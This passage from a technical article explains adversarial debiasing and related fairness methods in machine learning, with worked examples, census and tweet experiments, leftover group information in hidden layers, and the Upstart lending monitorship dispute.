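| g − proj_h(g) (no α term) | 0 | +0.3 |
| All three | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Without the projection, the district weight still rises, because the pull towards accuracy is stronger than the push against the adversary. Removing the α term instead leaves the district weight unchanged, and the predictor keeps any group information it already uses. Gradient reversal has no projection, so it corresponds to the second row, as does Wadsworth and colleagues' simplified version. A developer using either one could get the same change in the district weight by raising λ or α to 3, but would have to find that value by trial and error.

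The projection removes all overlap between the two gradients, even when making the predictor more accurate would also make the group harder to guess. In that case, it discards a useful part of the step, and the α term has to make up for it.

### Choosing the fairness criterion

The developer chooses among the fairness criteria by choosing what the adversary receives:

| Criterion | Adversary's inputs | Records used to train the adversary |
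|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | All |
| Equalized odds | Score and true label | All |
| Equal opportunity | Score | Only people whose true label is positive |

The opening confusion matrix of 200 job applicants shows why the label matters. An adversary given only the decision can use it to predict an applicant's group, because group 1 makes up 61% of the people the classifier recommended (50 of 82) and 42% of the rest (50 of 118). Training for demographic parity would therefore change this classifier.

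Now suppose the adversary also receives each applicant's label, suitable or unsuitable. Group 1 makes up 71% of the suitable applicants, both among those the classifier recommended and among those it did not. Among unsuitable applicants, the figure is 38% in both cases. The decision therefore adds no information about an applicant's group beyond what the label provides, so training for equalized odds would not change the classifier. If prejudiced supervisors produced the labels, the training would not remove the effects of that prejudice.

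Beutel and colleagues give the example of a model that detects dangerous posts and shouldn't be biased by topic. If they train the adversary only on harmless posts, the model can still use topic-specific clues, such as particular slurs, to recognise dangerous ones, but it shouldn't flag harmless posts about one topic more often than those about another. Consistent with this, their experiments on census data found that training the adversary on one income group, either high or low earners, did the most to equalise results within that group.

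The protected attribute can be a continuous value instead of a category. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to complete analogies using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. The adversary estimated how strongly each answer was associated with gender. For "he is to she as doctor is to what?", the ordinary model's top answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". After debiasing, they were "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" stayed at the top because it was the closest word to "doctor" in that set of embeddings.

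### A toy example

Zhang and colleagues also built an artificial example simple enough to show what happens to the weights. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 with equal probability, and r is the group number. A hidden quality, v, averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The developer has a noisy measurement of v, called u. The label is positive if another noisy measurement of v is above zero. The values of v within each group and the noise in each measurement follow bell curves with a variance of 1.

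The predictor receives r and u. With ordinary training, it becomes roughly

ŷ = σ(0.7u + 0.7r)

where σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. If the developer selects everyone with a score above 0.5, people in group 0 need a u above 0, but people in group 1 need only a u above −1. The selection rates are 50% and 92%. That is a wider gap than the one in the labels, which are positive for 50% and 76%.

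Deleting r doesn't solve the problem, because u is higher on average in group 1. Selecting everyone with u above 0 would pick 50% of group 0 and 76% of group 1.

When the researchers add an adversary that reads only the score, the predictor becomes roughly

ŷ = σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The weight on group membership is now negative. It cancels group 1's average advantage in u, because u − r has the same distribution in both groups. The threshold on u is −1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1, so the classifier selects 76% of each group.

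In this case, debiasing produced different cut-offs for different groups. If the groups were races and the classifier scored job applicants, Title VII's ban on race-based cut-offs for employment tests would be an obvious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues say the predictor usually has access to the protected attribute but doesn't need it. The predictor in this example does need it, because without r, the only predictor of this form that satisfies demographic parity gives u a weight of zero and everyone the same score. With real data, a predictor with many inputs can instead shift its weight to those less closely related to the group.

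### What the guarantee requires

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method achieves the chosen criterion. The proof compares the adversary's loss with the loss it would have if it did not use the score. With two groups of equal size, an adversary with no other information minimizes its loss by assigning each group a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other, an adversary that receives the decisions can reduce its loss to 0.50.

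If even the best possible adversary can't get its loss below 0.69, the scores must be unrelated to the group, because any relationship would have lowered the loss. The classifier then satisfies demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary's loss is instead compared with that of an adversary that is given only the true label.

The proof needs strong assumptions to show that training reaches that point. Both models must converge, meaning that their weights settle. The adversary's loss must also be convex in the adversary's weights (shaped like a single bowl) and concave in the predictor's (shaped like a single dome), so that the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks don't satisfy these conditions. They reasonably argue that proofs about machine learning models generally need such assumptions, but the guarantee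 still doesn't cover most models that people would use the method on.

The adversary must also be strong enough to detect how scores differ between groups. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so an adversary that can detect only linear relationships will miss the difference. But a threshold of 0.6 would select half of group B and nobody from group A. With a weak adversary, the proof rules out only the relationships that adversary could detect.

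A predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies the guarantee perfectly. Only the predictor's own loss keeps training away from that useless solution.

Later researchers have looked for guarantees that depend less on perfect training. *FairITR* still proves its result only for the best possible outcome of training. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* has a more practical aim: to keep the disparity in any later prediction below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, both set by the user.

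### The census experiment

Zhang and colleagues' main test used Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records that fairness researchers have used for years. The predictor estimated whether each person earned more than $50,000, from inputs that included education, occupation, marital status and sex. The researchers trained it with and without an adversary, aiming for equalized odds between men and women. The test data covered 5,421 women and 10,860 men.

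Debiasing reduced overall accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. The first two rows below show the error rates, and the last two follow from the paper's confusion matrices:

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Predicted to earn over $50,000 | 445 (8.2%) | 640 (11.8%) | 2,759 (25.4%) | 2,373 (21.9%) |
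| Wrong predictions | 385 (7.1%) | 576 (10.6%) | 1,891 (17.4%) | 1,949 (17.9%) |

The method met its own standard, since the two remaining differences between men's and women's error rates are about one percentage point or less and neither is statistically significant. The seemingly small loss of accuracy is about a sixth of the predictor's advantage over a model that predicts a low income for everyone, which would have been right 76.4% of the time.

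Suppose a lender used these predictions to decide who gets a credit card. The impact ratio would be 0.32 without debiasing (8.2 ÷ 25.4) and 0.54 with it (11.8 ÷ 21.9), so the debiased model would still fail the four-fifths rule. To pass while selecting the same number of men, it would have to select 948 women instead of 640. Failing the rule is consistent with the researchers' goal of equal error rates, which don't produce equal selection rates when 30% of the men and only 11% of the women have high incomes.

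Women made up a third of the test data but accounted for 191 of the debiased model's 249 additional errors. The model predicted high incomes for 195 more women, but only two more of these predictions were correct, and the other 193 were false positives. Among women predicted to have high incomes, the share who actually had them fell from 73% to 51%, while the share among men rose from 75% to 78%.

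The false negative rates became more equal almost entirely because the model missed 222 more high-earning men. High-earning women, whom a developer might most have wanted to help, gained almost nothing. False positives could help or harm lower-earning women, depending on whether they could repay what they borrowed.

Zhang and colleagues also report more equal error rates than Beutel and colleagues achieved on the same data. The comparison is weak evidence about the two methods because the models differed so much before debiasing, when the false negative rate for men was 37% in one and 18% in the other.

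### Why training is difficult

Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy". In the census experiment, the algorithm kept getting stuck in poor solutions, often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They fixed this by raising α in proportion to the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size.

The adversary's design may have contributed to the problem. It uses three quantities, s, sy and s(1 − y), where s is a sharpened version of the score and y is the true label. The label appears only when multiplied by s, so the adversary can hardly use it when a person's score is close to zero. An adversary for equalized odds should be able to use the label for everyone.

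The two models also have to improve at a similar pace. Edwards and Storkey explain that if the adversary is too good, the predictor gets only a weak gradient, and if the adversary is too poor, the gradient contains no useful information. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's training when it guessed more than, say, 90% of groups correctly, and to pause the rest of the network when it guessed fewer than 60%.

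The results of adversarial debiasing can vary a lot between runs. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports a gap in selection rates of 16.3 percentage points, plus or minus 7.5, from its own runs of adversarial debiasing on the Adult dataset. Researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to tune this one carefully, but ordinary users may not do so either.

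### Software and commercial use

Two free toolkits include the 2018 method. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* guide covers both demographic parity and equalized odds, and warns about "mode collapse", in which the predictor gives everyone the same answer. Its worked example, also on Adult, shows how much the results depend on tuning. With the basic settings, a model trained for demographic parity predicted a high income for 2.1% of women and 51.5% of men. After tuning, the figures were 25.7% and 12.9%. The guide presents this as an improvement, and the gap did shrink from 49 percentage points to 13. But the size of the gap doesn't show that men became the less selected group, or that the impact ratio was still only 0.50.

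IBM's toolkit, AIF360, uses the same three-part update, with α set to 0.1 by default. Its code gives the adversary the true label, as in the version for equalized odds, although its description of predictions that "cannot carry any group discrimination information" sounds like demographic parity. A developer who chose it to pass the four-fifths rule could still fail, as the census results show.

The clearest commercial examples are in lending. Zest AI's *Automating the search for the fairest model* describes software for banks and credit unions in which a second model tries to predict the borrower's race from the credit model's output. The lender then chooses from a range of models that balance accuracy and fairness differently. *Can an A.I. algorithm help end unfair lending?* (Kahn, 2020) reports figures from Zest's chief executive, who said that one car lender could offer 4% more loans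 to Black customers by giving up $2 of its average profit of $1,600 per loan.

Zest AI also says that it doesn't use protected-class data to train the credit model. This is true of the model's inputs, but Kahn explains that the adversary has access to race and sends corrections back to the credit model. Race therefore still influences the finished model's weights, which is why the legal status of such methods is unsettled. Many US lenders would also have to train the adversary on estimates of race, which contain errors.

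The online lender Upstart uses a variation. According to Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, the company trains its main credit model for accuracy alone and then leaves it unchanged. It trains a separate "adjuster" model to correct the predictions, keeping them close to the originals while making it harder for an adversary to infer protected attributes from them. This lets the company see exactly how much the fairness adjustment changes each prediction. Upstart says this method is faster and balances accuracy and fairness better than the standard one, but gives no figures.

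Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that monitored Upstart's lending, found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model with smaller disparities that it considered workable. Upstart rejected that model as too inaccurate and offered its own alternative, but Relman Colfax did not validate the improvements Upstart claimed for it. It isn't clear whether Upstart's alternative used adversarial debiasing. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether a fairer model performs well enough to replace the existing one.

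## What adversarial training leaves in the model

When adversarial debiasing works as intended, the adversary finishes training no better than chance at guessing people's groups. The classifier may still contain group information that a different model could find, because the result covers only one adversary, with one design and the data the developer gave it. To check, researchers freeze the finished classifier and train a new model, often called a probe or attacker, to predict each person's group from the classifier's hidden layer or scores.

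### Testing with a fresh classifier

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this test on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the hidden layer. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and choice of words, so they mostly reflected dialect. The data contained equal numbers of tweets for every combination of race and sentiment, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

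Without an adversary in training, a new classifier could predict race from the hidden layer with 64.5% accuracy. With one, the adversary's own accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance, but the hidden layer still held information about race. A new classifier of the same design as the adversary, trained afterwards on the same tweets, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

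Six points above chance is a small gap, but with 10,000 tweets in the check, random variation would rarely produce a deviation of more than one point. More information remained in the other tests. From a network that predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, newly trained classifiers recovered race 63.1% of the time, gender 58.5% and age 57.3%. In every case, adversarial training had removed some of the information but not all of it.

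Elazar and Goldberg found that fresh classifiers could predict the author's group even on the training tweets, so the network had not merely memorised how to clean those tweets. Rare words seem to be part of the explanation, because they get few updates in training and can keep a strong association with one group. Another likely reason is that the adversary trains on a hidden layer that keeps changing, while the fresh classifier trains on a fixed one.

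### The same problem in word embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found something similar in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They examined two methods that reduce gender bias by targeting the "gender direction", roughly the difference between the numbers for "he" and "she". After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because most words keep their distances from one another.

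Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to predict the direction of the bias in the other 4,000. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% before debiasing to 88.9% after one method, and from 98.7% to 96.5% after the other.

The test used the most biased words, which made it easy for the classifier, so the figures are weak evidence about typical words. Neither method was adversarial. Gonen and Goldberg expected the same result for Zhang and colleagues' adversarial version, which relies on the same gender direction, but did not test it.

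### When leftover information matters

A hidden layer can contain a lot of group information that hardly affects the final decisions. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) measured both the group information and its effect on decisions in models that predict the sentiment of tweets. The study skewed the training data so that 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in standard American English, but the test data had no such skew.

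| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Race guessed from hidden layer | Race guessed from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Several diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Training with one adversary cut the gap in true positive rates by more than half, but race was almost as easy to recover from the hidden layer as before, partly because the network was built on an existing language model that the training could not alter. Accuracy rose because dialect was a misleading clue in the unskewed test data. A different method, which deletes the directions that a simple classifier uses to identify race, cut recovery from the hidden layer to 66.6% but left a gap of 25.1 points in the true positive rates.

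If a lender uses only the final score, only the gap in decisions affects applicants. The hidden layer matters if the lender gives the layer's outputs to another team, which could train a new model on them and unknowingly use the leftover information. The 2018 survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* warns that a later user with a more powerful model may recover information the original adversary missed. This is a problem for any regulator asked to certify such data as fair.

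Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that many networks can't remove information about group membership even in principle. If a network always turns different inputs into different hidden-layer values, someone could in theory recover the inputs from those values, so no information is lost. Training can then only make group membership harder to infer. The argument assumes unlimited numerical precision and certain common types of network, so it doesn't rule out removal on a real computer.

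Their experiments do suggest that the problem occurs in practice. They tested eight methods on six data sets, using software that automatically searches for the best model to predict the group. An adversarially trained classifier made fairly equal decisions on criminal justice data, but the software could still find group information in its hidden layer. Methods that add randomness or heavily round the hidden-layer numbers did better, as the theory predicts.

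Adversarial training should probably leave some group information in the model. Suppose a hidden layer records only whether a patient has a disease, which affects 30% of men and 20% of women. Guessing "man" for everyone who is ill and "woman" for everyone else would be right for 30% of men and 80% of women. The average, 55%, is better than chance, even though the layer stores only the correct diagnosis. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this kind of case that being able to recover the group is not in itself evidence of unfairness.

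That seems right for equalized odds, which allows decisions to differ when the true labels do. But it doesn't justify everything that fresh classifiers find. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, sentiment was unrelated to race, so if a hidden layer had recorded only sentiment, fresh classifiers would have predicted race from it with 50% accuracy.

### Stronger adversaries and direct penalties

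Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce the leak of race from the sentiment network by strengthening the adversary. Larger adversaries did not help. Using five at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could not learn to predict sentiment at all.

Several adversaries may learn the same clues, and then the extra ones add little. Han, Baldwin and Cohn therefore added a penalty that grows when two adversaries process the hidden layer in similar ways, which pushes them to detect different signs of race. The penalty produced the best row in the table above, and results varied less between runs. Decisions became more equal, but the hidden layer still contained information about race.

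Other researchers avoid training a second model by dropping the adversary and directly penalising the statistical relationship between the hidden-layer numbers and the group. One common measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), compares every pair of people in a batch and rises if people from the same group tend to have more similar hidden-layer numbers than people from different groups. With a suitable definition of similarity, it is zero only when the numbers and the group are completely unrelated.

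Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, use this measure to divide the hidden layer in two. Training pushes group information into one part, and the classifier sees only the other. They prove a limit on the remaining gap:

gap ≤ c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC

Here B is the largest weight in the final layer, K is the number of categories, d is the number of hidden-layer values the classifier takes as input, and c depends on the sizes of the groups. The limit is looser when one group is very small.

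The "gap" in this formula measures the difference between the groups' average raw outputs, not their selection rates. It would be zero in the earlier example, where both groups averaged 0.5 but only members of group B scored above 0.6. The version of HSIC that FAIRSPLIT uses in training can detect this kind of difference, but the proof uses a simpler version that can't.

Recent tests show that removal is still difficult. Parikh and colleagues trained networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, with an adversary trying to predict the patient's sex. Newly trained classifiers still recovered sex almost perfectly, scoring about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. In a smaller exploration of 51 settings, with one run each, an HSIC penalty could bring the score close to chance, but with some loss of diagnostic accuracy.

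The type of fresh classifier matters too. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) describes adversarial training on voice recordings to hide gender, age and accent. Linear classifiers recovered less afterwards, but more flexible ones still found demographic information. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also found attributes recoverable after adversarial training, and explains this by the adversaries' limited capacity and the attributes' correlation with what the model predicts. A tester should therefore try several types of classifier, on people who weren't in the training data, and report the results for the hidden layer and the scores separately.

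### How training goes wrong

Adversarial training can fail because the two models keep adjusting to each other. Suppose group 1 scores higher than group 2. The adversary learns to treat a high score as a sign of group 1, and the predictor responds by lowering group 1's scores. If it lowers them too far, group 2 scores higher. The adversary's rule is then worse than chance, so the adversary reverses it, and the predictor starts raising group 1's scores again.

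A stripped-down version shows the cycle. Let w be group 1's average score minus group 2's, and let u be how strongly the adversary treats a high score as a sign of group 1. At each step, u rises by half of w, and w falls by half of u. Starting from w = 1 and u = 0, the gap w goes

1, 1, 0.75, 0.25, −0.44, −1.19, −1.83

The gap passes through zero, and after six steps it is larger than at the start, in the opposite direction. In real training, the predictor's own loss and shrinking step sizes, among other things, dampen this overshoot. But the example shows why an adversary's accuracy can stay around 50% while the scores contain group information at almost every step.

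The strength of the adversary, α or λ in the earlier formulas, is hard to set. Raising it can make the protected attribute easier to recover. When Elazar and Goldberg tripled it, the fresh classifier's accuracy on race rose from 56.0% to 60.2%. At five times the default, the sentiment predictions were no better than chance. Han, Baldwin and Cohn found that the gaps between groups shrank as they raised the strength to around 1, then grew again once it passed about 16.

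Even with fixed settings, the results of adversarial training can vary widely with the random starting point. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) trained the same adversarial model from five different random starting points. Its accuracy averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, compared with half a point for ordinary training. A developer who trains only once may therefore report a result well above or below the model's average.

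A predictor that gives everyone the same score passes every test for leftover information. Parikh and colleagues included a constant output among their 51 settings for comparison, and it met their standard for removal but was useless for diagnosis. Partial collapse toward a single score is harder to notice. In one of their experiments on census data, using a non-adversarial method, the gap in error rates was 40 points at one threshold and only 6 at another, because the model predicted few high incomes for anyone at the second threshold. Checking accuracy and the number of people selected in each group would reveal both problems.

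Adversarial training sometimes achieves the wrong fairness goal. An adversary that never sees the true label pushes the model towards demographic parity, but the 2022 paper points out that most work on debiasing language models aims for equal opportunity. The paper proposes an adversary with one part shared by all labels and another specific to each label. On the tweets, this cut the remaining gap in true positive rates from 7.1 to 4.8 points, and the standard deviation in accuracy from 10 points to half a point.

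Training for the wrong fairness goal can make a classifier less fair by the measure the developer cares about. Parikh and colleagues altered Dutch census data to widen the difference in base rates between men and women, then used a non-adversarial method to hide sex without regard to the label. The gap in selection rates fell from 30 points to 1, but the gap in error rates rose from 5 points to 31.

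### When the population changes

A model that treats groups equally in testing may stop doing so once the mix of applicants changes. A group's selection rate depends on its base rate:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and half of each group is suitable. It selects 50% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. A year later, only 20% of group 2's applicants are suitable, perhaps because the employer advertised in different places. The unchanged classifier now selects 32% of group 2 (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20), so the impact ratio falls to 0.64.

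Equalized odds still holds after this change because the error rates are the same as before. Parikh and colleagues prove that this is true in general if, within each group, suitable people still resemble the suitable people in the training data and unsuitable people still resemble the unsuitable ones. They also tested the result using their non-adversarial method. In models trained for parity on data with equal base rates, the gap in selection rates grew from 2 points to 19 as the base rates moved apart. In models trained for equalized odds, the gap in error rates stayed between about 3 and 5 points.

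The condition is hard to meet. If a new recruitment campaign brings in suitable people with unfamiliar work histories, the classifier may miss more of them in one group than in the other, and then neither property is guaranteed to hold. The adversary can't correct this, because the developer discarded it after training.

### Missing and wrong group labels

An adversary can learn only from people whose group the developer knows. In the 2022 paper's collection of online biographies, only 28% had labels for both gender and economic status. The researchers trained the classifier on all the biographies and the adversary on the labelled ones, which kept more data for the main task but worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Beutel and colleagues had shown that labels for a few hundred people can be enough to reduce a gap. But the adversary may miss patterns that matter for people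 who don't disclose their group if they differ from those who do.

Random mistakes in the labels mainly weaken the adversary's training signal, and they also make the leftover information look smaller than it is. If two groups are equal in size and a fifth of the labels in each are wrong, a fresh classifier that is right 56% of the time will seem to be right only 53.6% of the time (0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.2).

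Systematic mistakes in the labels for a protected attribute can make adversarial training target the wrong attribute. The biographies' economic labels, "wealthy" or "rest", came from the country where each person was based, so an adversary trained on them would learn to detect countries. In the tweets, hiding "race" meant hiding dialect, which might do little for a Black author who writes in standard American English. Lenders face the same problem when they train an adversary on race estimated from surnames and addresses.

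### Groups that intersect

Separate adversaries for race and sex can both do no better than chance even when the classifier's decisions reveal information about the combination of the two. In the earlier example of a classifier that selected 60% of white women and Black men but 40% of white men and Black women, each adversary would be right only 50% of the time. An adversary predicting which of the four subgroups a person belongs to could be right 30% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and training against it would push the model to close the gap in selection rates.

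Few methods have been built to handle more than two groups. Shkabrii and colleagues compared seven earlier methods and found that five, as published, handled only two. The adversarial method could in principle handle more, but its original paper did not test this.

The 2022 paper tested a standard adversary on the biographies, with four combinations of gender and economic status and 28 occupations. With accuracy allowed to fall by up to 5%, the adversary reduced the gap in true positive rates by about 15%, compared with about 80% for the two groups of tweets. The two tasks differed in many other ways, including the share of missing labels, so the extra groups may not be the main cause of the smaller reduction. But each added attribute divides the data further, leaving the adversary fewer examples of the smallest subgroups to learn from.

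## Other ways to reduce a disparity, and how they compare

The main alternatives to adversarial debiasing are changing the training data, the training objective or the thresholds. A developer can also train many similar models and keep the one with the smallest disparity.

### Changing the data, the objective or the thresholds

Reweighting makes some training records count for more than others. In the opening confusion matrix, 50 of 100 people in group 1 were suitable but only 20 of 100 in group 2. If each suitable person in group 1 counts as 0.7 people and each one in group 2 as 1.75, both groups have the equivalent of 35 suitable people. The developer also reweights the unsuitable people so that each group has the equivalent of 65, and the group then no longer predicts the label. Repairing the data changes the inputs. Feldman and colleagues, who turned the four-fifths rule into a formula,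 proposed replacing each person's value with the value at the same rank in a distribution shared by all groups. The top tenth of group 2 on an aptitude test would then have the same scores as the top tenth of group 1. The developer can train any model on data adjusted in either way, but can't be sure how large the model's gap between groups will be.

A fairness penalty adds the gap to the loss that training tries to reduce:

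L = L_P + λ × |average score in group 1 − average score in group 2|

Here L_P is the usual prediction loss, and a higher λ puts more weight on closing the gap. Training is simpler than with an adversary because the developer doesn't have to balance the training of two models. This penalty compares only the groups' average scores, while others, such as HSIC, compare the full distributions. Alternatively, the developer can set a constraint, such as a gap of at most five percentage points, and have the algorithm look for the most accurate model that satisfies it.

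Setting a separate threshold for each group after training leaves the model unchanged. In the earlier bell-curve example, group A's scores averaged 60 and group B's 55, so thresholds of 60 and 55 would select half of each group. Equal error rates can be harder to achieve. Suppose a lender can approve 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in group 1, but the model is less accurate for group 2, where the lender can approve only 70% of good borrowers if it approves 20% of bad ones. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to ignore the scores of one in six people in group 1 and approve a fifth of those people at random. This makes decisions worse for group 1 without improving them for group 2. A lender that tolerates a small gap needs less randomness, or none. US law also prohibits thresholds that differ by race or sex in employment tests.

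The methods differ in what the developer must control and when the developer must know people's groups:

| Method | Access required | When group data is required |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Training data | Before training |
| Repairing inputs | Training data and new applicants' data | Before training and at each decision |
| Penalty, constraint or adversary | Training algorithm | During training |
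| Thresholds by group | Scores | When setting thresholds and at each decision |
| Search among models | Ability to train repeatedly | When comparing finished models |

### Searching among equally accurate models

Training usually involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order. Changing the random seed, the number that determines these choices, produces a slightly different model. Many different models can be about equally accurate, which researchers call "model multiplicity". If their disparities differ, a developer can train several models, discard any that are not accurate enough and keep the one with the smallest disparity.

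Hays, Laufer and colleagues tested this on census, employment and mortgage data in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2026). Among models trained in the same way, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five.

Those ranges include the extremes of thousands of models, so a realistic search would reduce the gap less. With one common method on the Adult census data, the average gap was 10.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the best of 60 models would have a gap of about 8 points. That reduction is useful and takes very little work, but most of the gap remains.

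A critic can always argue that the next model might have been better. Hays and colleagues therefore designed a stopping rule based on the expected gain from one more model:

expected gain = chance of beating the best model so far × average improvement if it does

The developer knows neither quantity but can put a limit on each. The improvement can't be larger than the best gap so far, u, because a gap can't shrink below zero. For the chance of improving, the researchers prove an upper limit after t models (for t of 2 or more):

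p_t = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

δ is the accepted risk, such as 0.05, that the limit is wrong. The developer stops when u × p_t falls below the cost of training another model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one point.

Suppose a lender pays $500 to train each model and values each one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000. It can then stop when the expected gain from training another model is below half a point. Its best model so far has a gap of 8 points. After 60 models, p_t is 11.3%, so the expected gain could still be 0.9 points. If no better model turns up, the lender can stop after 122 models.

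The limit is conservative because the first 60 models might have been unusually bad, and the limit has to hold whenever the developer decides to stop. Before any results are known, the chance that the 61st model will beat all of the first 60 is only 1 in 61, or 1.6%.

The lender can show the resulting certificate to a court or its own compliance staff. With 95% confidence, one more model trained in the same way would reduce the gap by less than half a point on average. The certificate doesn't cover other inputs, more data or a different kind of model, unless the training procedure already varied those at random.

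This lender has spent $61,000 by the time it stops, although it values removing the whole gap at only $8,000. Cheaper training doesn't solve the problem, because the lender must then continue until the expected gain is even smaller. Assuming that better models are rarer than worse ones halves the limit on the improvement and lets the lender stop after 54 models. Even so, the certificate makes sense mainly for a company that needs the evidence, for example to defend against a lawsuit.

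In their experiments, Hays and colleagues could calculate the true expected gain, which fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models and in several cases was extremely small after fewer than ten. In practice, developers don't know this figure and have to rely on the limit, which falls more slowly. With a best gap of 8 points, lowering the limit to 0.05 points would take about 1,700 models. Training them would cost about seven cents at the researchers' rate of about $0.00004 per model, but the researchers used samples of only 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, which makes each model more expensive and probably makes the models more alike.

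The model with the smallest measured gap also probably owes part of that result to chance in the test data, so its gap will tend to be larger in use. The proof assumes that chance contributes at least as much to each new best model's result as to the previous one's. This assumption often failed in the experiments. For one method on employment data, the true gain exceeded the limit at some point in 38% of searches, compared with a target of 5%. The same method had no such failures on mortgage data. The researchers attribute the failures to their artificial setup, which drew from a fixed pool of models. They may be right, but a court should see the rule work in a real search before relying on it. In any case, a developer should measure the chosen model's gap again on fresh data.

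Developers can combine a search with the other methods. Adversarial debiasing is a good candidate because its results vary widely from run to run.

### The dispute over Upstart's model

The search for an alternative model at Upstart, an online lender, ended in disagreement over how accurate the alternative had to be. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of education data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

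In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor looked for alternatives to the model if a group's impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant, a stricter trigger than the four-fifths rule. Approvals of Black applicants met both conditions in 2021 and early 2022. The monitor found no single input that acted as a close proxy for race, but it could not test combinations of inputs inside the model. Upstart had already updated its model by the time the monitor found a workable alternative, so the monitor asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on later versions.

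Any measurement of a model's accuracy is uncertain, and Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to allow for that. Suppose the current model's accuracy score is 0.800, and its performance in practice could plausibly fall between 0.795 and 0.805. An alternative with a smaller disparity scores 0.797. Under the monitor's standard, Upstart should adopt the alternative, because nobody can be confident that it will perform worse. Upstart argued that this standard would unacceptably reduce its models' accuracy.

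Upstart had adopted nearly all of the other recommendations by the time the monitor, Relman Colfax, published its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). The monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative to match the original model's measured performance, but warned that under that requirement lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt less discriminatory models.

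The monitor is right that requiring an exact match makes a search nearly pointless. But under the monitor's own standard, a noticeably worse model could qualify when a lender has little test data, because the range of uncertainty is wide. Repeated replacements could also lower accuracy a little each time, unless the lender keeps comparing them with the original. It would be better to agree before the search on how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, and to test the models on enough data to detect a loss of that size. Hays and colleagues avoid the dispute by assuming that the developer has already set a minimum accuracy.

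The monitor, Relman Colfax, found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none exceeded its threshold for concern. *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (Protect Borrowers, 2024) describes this as a finding of no pricing disparities.

### Which method works best?

The most direct comparison comes from *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, the December 2025 paper that reported very uneven results from adversarial debiasing. Its authors tested several methods on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. The figures below are averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

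| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates (points) | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Direct parity penalty | 82.4% | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| HSIC penalty | 82.9% | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 18.5 ± 1.2 |
| The paper's own penalty | 83.3% | 2.4 ± 0.9 | 2.3 ± 1.0 |
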